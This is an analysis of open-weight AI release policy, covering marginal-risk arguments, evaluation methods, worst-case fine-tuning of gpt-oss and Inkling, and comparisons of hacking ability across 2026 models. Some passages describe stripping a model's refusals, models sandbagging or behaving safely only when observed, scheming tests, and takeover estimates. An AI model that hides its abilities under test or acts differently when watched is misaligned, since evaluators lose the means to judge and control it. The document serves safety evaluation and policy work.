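The imaginary model from the first section completes 60 of 100 simulated break-ins, and the best model already available for download completes 55. Suppose also that the best closed model completes 80, and that closed models first reached 60 seven months ago. Whether the developer may publish depends on the form of the rule:

| A model may be published if it completes | Decision today | What moves the limit |
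|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 break-ins | Withhold | Nothing, unless someone revises it |
| At most 5 more than the best open-weight model | Publish | Each stronger open-weight release |
| At least 15 fewer than the best closed model | Publish | Each stronger closed model |
| No more than closed models could twelve months ago | Withhold for five months | Time, as long as closed models improve |

Only the fixed level can stop publication for good. It also blocks models that add nothing, such as a second model that completes 55.

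A limit tied to the best closed model has a different weakness. If a closed developer's next model completes 95 break-ins, the limit for open weights rises to 80, even though nobody outside that company has been able to run such a capable model without safeguards. Tse and colleagues use the comparison with closed models more cautiously, to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. They recommend third-party audits and the most intensive testing for an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed models, standard tests for one that equals them, and lighter measures for one well below them. However the model compares, the developer must suspend its release if it crosses one of their red lines.

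A fixed delay guarantees defenders time to prepare between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability (the adaptation period), but it does not limit how dangerous models eventually become. The delay matters only if it is longer than the existing gap between closed and open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues put that gap at less than a year in early 2026, so a two-year delay would have held back every leading open-weight model, while a delay of a month or two might have held back none.

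AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes rules that would keep open models behind closed ones. It argues that lawmakers rely too heavily on safeguards in the model, even though social media platforms, cybersecurity companies and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can also stop misuse. The same argument applies to a fixed danger threshold set without considering those other defences.

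### The case for marginal risk

Withholding a model does not protect anyone from harm that attackers can already do by other means, and it deprives everyone else of the model's benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) therefore argues that analysts should measure how much risk open models add beyond the risk from closed models and older technology. The paper notes that an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Counting a model's correct answers about pathogens therefore does not measure how much risk it adds.

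Their method has six steps, and they apply it to several dangers, including fake sexual images of real people. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it comes mostly from individuals and online groups who target people they know or public figures. Next the analyst estimates the risk that would exist without open models. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. The third step is to list existing defences, such as a nonprofit that coordinates takedowns across platforms.

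In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence that open models increase the risk. They do in this case, because a skilled user can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, and people without that skill can then use the fine-tuned model. In the fifth step, the analyst judges how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading, but authorities can crack down on versions made for this purpose. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the conclusion.

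Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this harm. They concluded that the models added little to the danger of automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders already had tools for that. But they reached this second conclusion in February 2024, assuming that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its skill at finding flaws, so a developer today would have to repeat the analysis.

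### How often developers do the analysis

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong.

The idea caught on quickly. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that governments and developers should judge openness by marginal risk. Practice has lagged behind. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that the leading open-weight developers tested their models rigorously. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations, and Meta said it had tested whether its models could help with chemical and biological weapons but published neither methods nor results.

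*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It checked for four evaluation approaches of its own rather than Kapoor's six steps. One family met all four, and most met none. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing ones. A developer that skips this comparison has no basis for claiming that its model adds little risk.

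Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not compare the added risk with the benefits of release, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Compared with what?

The result also depends on the baseline. The 120-fold difference in the previous section came from comparing publication with hosting the same model. Comparing a new model with those already available for download can give a much smaller figure.

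For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. It then performed about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3 and better than DeepSeek's open-weight model R1. The comparison with o3 suggests that publishing gpt-oss added almost no danger, but the comparison with R1 suggests that it added some. R1 is the better baseline because anyone could download it and remove its refusals, while o3 remained behind OpenAI's safeguards.

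*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a baseline may or may not include the company's own earlier models. If it does, each release raises the baseline for the next. The paper also warns against including models that competitors are expected to release, since every company could then act recklessly because it expected the others to.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a model adds no risk just because an equally capable one with weaker safeguards is already available. For misuse, this would require attackers to know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A new model can also add accident risk. Harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people who receive it, whatever other models exist, and if two models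 each have a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent.

They also describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four was enough to cause the cancer. Some courts would still hold all five owners liable.

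### How small steps add up

The main objection to judging each model by its marginal risk, which the break-in example raised, is that small increases add up. If the rule allows each release to add 5 percent to the existing risk, 20 releases could raise the risk to 2.65 times its starting level (1.05^20). At one release a month, this would take 20 months, even with every developer following the rule. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning without the numbers.

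*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, is fixed, so later increases in risk remain visible. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available and rises with them. The paper found that developers' policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one allows "risk creep".

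A cap on cumulative risk would address the objection. Suppose regulators set the cap at 1.5 times the risk on a chosen date. If each release raised the total by 5 percent, eight releases would bring it to 1.48 times the original level, and a ninth would exceed the cap at 1.55. Developers could still release a model that added no risk, which a fixed capability threshold might prevent. If better defences reduced the total, developers could release more models.

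A cap on total risk would be difficult to apply because somebody would have to estimate the risk from all developers' models and decide who could use the remaining allowance. If the allowance went to whoever published first, developers would have a reason to hurry, and one reckless release could use up all of it. The cap would also need a safety margin in case the estimate proved too low. Tse and colleagues propose a weaker measure that is easier to carry out, in which each developer periodically reviews whether cumulative trends in capability call for a different threshold.

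Some critics reject the marginal-risk approach altogether. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but hardly when the act puts everyone's lives at risk. The essay also objects that normalising such decisions undermines cooperation, since companies should be agreeing not to build models that pose unacceptable risks. This is a good reason not to treat marginal risk as the goal of policy. It is less useful to a developer whose competitors have already published their models, because withholding one more will not remove theirs.

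### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. This figure is an average over all possible outcomes, most of which involve no attack. He still thought the benefits of publishing such models probably outweighed the harm.

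Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. He thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about a third of a percentage point, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt does expect rare, extreme events to account for much of the total. He stresses that the figure is very uncertain and depends on how many people with at least slight competence would attempt an attack. Publicity about one attack might also inspire others, as happens with mass shootings in the United States.

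The estimate compares a situation where such models are available with open weights to one where none are and closed models have strong safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The 100,000 deaths are therefore the effect of making this level of ability openly available at all, not the effect of each release. Once one such model was public, the developer of a second could correctly say that its own model added far fewer deaths.

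In a reply to the essay, Vasco Grilo asked whether any formal models supported the figure. Grilo had calculated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, equivalent to about 2.36 million deaths in 2025. Greenblatt's figure would raise that death toll by 4.24 percent, and Grilo had little idea whether this was too low or too high. Greenblatt answered that he knew of more formal estimates from expert surveys, but they were not yet public. He had written in the essay that his figure was similar to those of relevant experts.

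A rule that let each release add 5 percent to pandemic deaths would permit the 100,000 added deaths in Grilo's calculation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating added risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Why Greenblatt thinks the benefits may be larger

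Greenblatt values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, counting each life at $1 million to $10 million. To match that, publishing the weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1 to 1 percent more than hosting the same models would, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. If nothing else mattered, he would consider publication harmful.

But he is more worried about later AI systems that could do all human intellectual work. He puts the chance that such systems seize control at roughly 30 percent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 percent of humanity on average. Open weights could reduce this danger because researchers outside the AI companies could retrain the models and study how they work internally. Wider access would also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

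With a world population of 8.2 billion, Greenblatt's 20 percent means about 1.6 billion expected deaths. Reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, which would offset the deaths he expects from biological weapons in a year. An increase of the same size would instead add another 100,000 deaths to those from biological weapons. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably harmful. He does not fully justify his view that the overall effect is good. His conclusion therefore depends on whether open weights make a takeover slightly more or slightly less likely, and nobody can measure an effect that small. The benefit would also shrink if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, or if governments and companies handled the later risks competently.

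Given this uncertainty, he does not campaign for publication, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he considers it an aggressive act for a company to take on its own. He also advises people who are mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against it, partly because open-weight models are popular and the fight would hurt campaigners politically. He would rather they pressed companies to keep their existing safety commitments and be honest about dangers. He thinks companies that do publish such models should at least support stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders and remove virology data from the training material, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

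His argument applies only up to a certain level of ability. He expects open weights to become harmful overall once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50 percent, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that greatly accelerate research into new biological weapons, but thinks releasing their weights would probably be harmful too.

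## Which tests can show whether a model is safe to release openly?

Greenblatt's limits, like any capability threshold, are useful only if a developer can tell whether a model has reached them. The easiest measure is the amount of computing used in training, which takes almost no effort to calculate. The most demanding tests require months of laboratory work or a deliberate attempt to make the model dangerous.

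### Training compute

Developers measure training compute by adding up the calculations their computers perform during training, or the hours those computers run. They can estimate the total before training begins, so a compute threshold can be used to decide in advance which models to test further.

Training compute is a rough measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer. With tools such as web search and a programming environment, the smaller model scored 98.7 percent on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the larger one scored 97.9 percent. On a test of repairing real software, the smaller model was less than two points behind. A compute limit between the two would have separated models that were almost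 equally good at repairing software, though the smaller one fell further behind on questions that require scientific knowledge.

Compute totals also leave out what a model learns from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's output, which gives the new model some of the other's ability without repeating the other's training. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab used data from other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of its open-weight model, Inkling. Inkling's compute total does not include the computing used to train Kimi K2.5.

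The compute total also doesn't reflect how long a model works on each problem. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4 percent on the same competition at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5 percent at its highest, with identical weights. A low compute total is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, although a high total is still a reason to test one.

### General benchmarks

A general benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. A developer could closely examine any model that scores above the best open-weight model on such an index.

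General ability is a fair guide to dangerous ability. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology data used to train gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general scores whose biology data had not been cut this way. In hacking tests, most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. But a developer can train a model heavily in one subject, so two models with the same general score may differ in how dangerous they are.

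Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most models do well on them. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares nine open and closed models on the 2026 edition of the mathematics competition, and all of them score between 94.2 and 99.9 percent. A threshold based on the competition would therefore barely separate the weakest of the nine from the strongest. The same models range from 26.6 to 53.3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

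### Tests in biology and hacking

Domain tests measure skills an attacker would need. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about problems in a virology laboratory. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a vulnerable program or decode a message to retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. The score is the share of questions or exercises the model solves.

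Developers usually decide what score would be dangerous by looking at how well human experts do on the same test. OpenAI built one test by introducing errors into 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. Twelve scientists with doctorates took it. The company set its warning level at 36.4 percent, the 80th percentile of their scores, and every model it tested scored lower. Because only twelve people took the test, that level depends on the scores of the best two or three.

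The choice of baseline can also decide the outcome. Another OpenAI test covers tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up through practice. Every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63 percent, but none matched the 80 percent scored by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A developer could report either that its model outperformed most experts or that it had not reached expert level.

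OpenAI had no human baseline for hacking, though it expected that a professional could solve all the cyber ranges and most of the capture-the-flag exercises. It stopped reporting results on high-school exercises because they were too easy to indicate risk. The cyber ranges were too hard to be useful, since no model completed any of them, even with hints, and a score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding.

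### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and pursue whatever looks promising, so they can find dangers that a fixed set of questions does not cover. The result is usually a judgement rather than a number, but a developer could still set a threshold in advance, for instance by agreeing not to release the weights if most of the experts conclude that the model would give a novice substantial help with a weapon.

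Judgements about whether a model is safe to release openly depend on who takes part in the tests and on the time and tools they have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes red-teaming as well suited to finding out whether a model can produce or assess ideas for a biological threat. The Forum prefers controlled studies, in which non-experts try to solve practical problems, for finding out whether a model can help them do so.

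### Controlled studies with people

In an uplift study, researchers randomly give some participants access to AI and others only ordinary resources, then compare how often each group succeeds. A developer could withhold a model if, say, access to it doubled the success rate. Two studies published in 2026 show how much the result depends on the task.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific and programming experience did coding tasks. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

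The benefit was much smaller in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

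That range is too wide to show whether the model crosses a threshold set at double the success rate, since the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. To detect a doubling from 6.6 percent reliably, the researchers would have needed roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

The trial still shows why a high test score may not lead to harm. The participants used models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, much as someone with downloaded weights could. They obtained useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in another task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an actual attacker would also have to find a laboratory and acquire dangerous materials. Hacking tests are probably closer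 to reality because real attackers also work on a computer, although most test networks have nobody defending them.

The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and newer models may make fewer of those mistakes. Few developers would delay each release that long, so such trials are more useful for estimating how much a model with a given score on a cheaper test would actually help users.

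### Worst-case testing: gpt-oss

In worst-case testing, the developer modifies the model as an attacker could if the weights were published. It removes the model's refusals, tries to raise its dangerous abilities through further training, and runs the domain tests again. The developer can then compare the highest score with the experts' level or with the score of a reference model, an existing model whose danger it has already assessed.

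OpenAI carried out such a study before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, to estimate the most a capable attacker could get out of the model. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They examined biology and hacking but left out AI self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's policy, because the model was not close to a dangerous level in that area.

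The researchers first trained the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with no loss of ability on general benchmarks. They then gave one version extra practice in biology, with access to a web browser, and another extra practice in hacking exercises. For comparison they used OpenAI's hosted model o3, without its refusals, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed as follows:

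| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above most, below their consensus |
| Errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below the median |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher | Below the warning level |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference | Higher |
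| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 | No comparison reported |

The one-point lead over o3 means little, because o3 scores higher on the same test in the model card, which reports results for the release version of the model rather than the near-final version in the study. On professional-level hacking exercises, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3. The extra training had helped only slightly, and no other method the researchers tried added more than four points.

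OpenAI drew two conclusions from these scores to support releasing gpt-oss. The first was that the model was below the "High" level of biological ability, which OpenAI's policy defines as enough to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, and gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall. The second was that publishing the weights would add little danger, because other open-weight models scored nearly as well. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either area.

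The first conclusion depends on whether OpenAI judged o3 correctly. The company was already treating another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was probably not far below that threshold. The researchers acknowledged that they might have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training sets were small and their software tools simple. They did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. On the other hand, they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

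OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

The study could measure only what was possible in August 2025. That December, OpenAI expected its upcoming models to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). That forecast was not about gpt-oss, but attackers can run gpt-oss with software tools that did not exist when OpenAI tested it.

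### Worst-case testing: Inkling

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before releasing it. They wrote this before Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026. The lab did such a study for Inkling, alongside internal tests and outside reviews.

The internal tests of Inkling covered its knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered other kinds of misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

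Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for whether the model would help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

This assessment covered more dangers than OpenAI's, but outsiders have less evidence with which to check it. The model card reports how well Inkling refuses harmful requests, which matters little once someone has removed the refusals. It gives no scores for dangerous ability in biology or hacking. The card also does not state how large an increase in risk would count as material, so another developer could not apply the same threshold to its own model. The company acknowledges that it has not yet decided what evidence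 should justify each expansion of access, or how to measure whether the wider world is ready.

### What worst-case tests can miss

An attacker can modify a model in more ways than a developer has time to test. Casper and colleagues note that the choice of training data and settings strongly affects the outcome, and that a safeguard may withstand one kind of modification but fail against another. Research has focused mostly on fine-tuning and much less on pruning or merging models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessment requires malicious fine-tuning, but that how to do this rigorously is an open problem.

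A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It could do a dangerous task badly despite being able to do it well, or behave safely only when it appears to be observed. Apollo Research's work on Inkling included checks for whether the model recognised tests. Fine-tuning offers some protection against hidden abilities, because rewarding success can bring out skills the model was not showing. It helps less with tendencies such as deception, because further training can change the behaviour being tested.

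### Profiles of attackers

How alarming a score is depends partly on who would use the model. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional-level hacking exercises at least once. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would probably alert the defenders.

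*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a master's project by James Zhang at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers profile the attacker before testing. The profile covers technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026 and found that most were vaguer than this. One of the most specific, from the coding company Magic, described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million. Microsoft's policy referred to "low-skilled" attackers without saying how little skill that meant, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published such descriptions.

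An attacker profile makes it harder for a developer to choose convenient assumptions. Once the developer has fixed the attacker's money and time, those limits largely determine how many attempts the model gets and how much fine-tuning to do. The developer cannot quietly switch to a weaker attacker after an alarming result, and other developers can repeat the test on the same terms.

But a profile does not show how many such attackers exist. Testing open weights also requires at least two profiles, an expert who alters the model and a novice who downloads the altered copy. OpenAI's assumed attacker, who has a $1 million budget, fits the first profile, and the novices studied by Hong and colleagues fit the second. No study described here gives novices a model that experts have made as dangerous as they can.

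### Which results could support a decision today

Worst-case testing is the best available basis for deciding whether to release a model's weights, provided that human experts have taken the same domain tests. The developer has a good reason to release the model if a well-funded attempt to make it dangerous leaves it far below the experts' level, but not if it falls only slightly short, because an attacker may find a better method.

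Controlled studies with people rank second. They come closest to measuring real harm, but are too slow and imprecise to guide most individual release decisions. Domain tests of the unmodified model rank third and red-teaming fourth. An alarming result from either is enough to justify withholding the weights, but a reassuring one doesn't show what capabilities fine-tuning would add. General benchmarks rank fifth and are best for deciding which models need the expensive tests. Training compute ranks last and is useful for planning tests before a model exists.

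Even the best of these tests becomes less useful as a model approaches a threshold. In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached the next threshold using existing methods. A developer with similar results could not use these tests to justify publishing a model's weights.

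## How close have open-weight models come to the danger levels closed developers reported?

By the summer of 2026, the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models from February, one of which OpenAI had treated as a serious cyber risk. They were still well short of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release that April. In biology, open-weight models have probably passed the level at which closed developers first warned of danger in 2025, but there is much less evidence for this.

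### What closed developers reported

| Date | Model | What its developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
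| February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic could not confidently rule out that it would help state weapons programmes |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic restricted access because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own |
| By December 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI rated both "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its policy |

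In their reports up to February 2026, closed developers mostly said they were unsure whether a model had reached a danger threshold. They tightened their safeguards because they could not show that the model was below it. If an open-weight model is as capable as one of these models, its danger has not been ruled out either.

Mythos Preview was a larger step. Anthropic limited it to a select group of American organisations, amid warnings about biological weapons as well as hacking, Shen (2026) reports in the South China Morning Post. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps it has seen in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

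### Counting the months

Evaluators usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding a closed model that it matches and counting the months between the two releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the chance that the model solves the task to be 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the test results, then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

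DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent chance of solving, DeepSeek's model would therefore succeed about 7 percent of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the same model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two that are not public.

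The capability gap implied by a lag in months also depends on how fast closed models were improving at the time. A four-month lag may mean a small gap or one as large as the jump to Mythos Preview. UK AISI warns that its results, which match open-weight models to closed ones from February 2026 or earlier, do not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the April jump.

### Hacking tests

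UK AISI estimates that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, is four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. To measure the lag, the institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The institute also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over this network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

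OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, so an open-weight model reached a declared level of concern on these tasks within four months. GLM-5.2 also equalled Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's warning about that model concerned weapons of mass destruction, and hacking scores are not evidence about that risk.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, placing the model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6. One of its tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, in which a model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns partial credit for each milestone on the way to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for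 Mythos Preview.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI then launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

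Those percentages understate the difference, because Kimi K3 earned all its credit for milestones that come before code execution. It did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average and completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete that network, in April, so an open-weight model did the same about three months later, though much less reliably. By then, the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

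When runs are cheap, an attacker can partly make up for a model's unreliability by trying repeatedly. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run on its networks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a real network, though, each failed break-in would give the defenders another chance to notice.

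| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | UK AISI's short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months ahead |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months ahead |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's hard capture-the-flag exercises | 32 percent | GPT-5.5: 71 percent |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI's short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months ahead |
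| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Step 11 of 32, level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months ahead |
| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21 percent | Mythos Preview: 57 percent |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | ExploitBench | 32 percent | Leading US models: 76 percent |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Leading US models: step 28.5 |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the capture-the-flag exercises from a subset of them. Scores also vary slightly between reports, so small differences mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, three points more than in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier.

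CAISI ran these capability tests on versions of the American models without their usual filters. The public cannot get that performance from the hosted versions, but anyone with enough hardware can get GLM-5.2's. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. A downloadable model that is four months behind may be the most capable one available to an attacker whose requests hosted models block.

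### What "matching Mythos" means

In June 2026 Chinese models seemed to have caught up with Mythos at finding software bugs. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. Researchers found that, with additional prompting, both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 could match Mythos. The Chinese security company 360 also said that its new bug-finding tool matched Mythos.

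This result shows parity only in finding flaws, which is an early stage of an attack. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, where the model already has the flaw and must build the attack. The bug-finding result may matter more to defenders than to attackers, because defenders need to find a flaw to repair it but don't need to exploit it.

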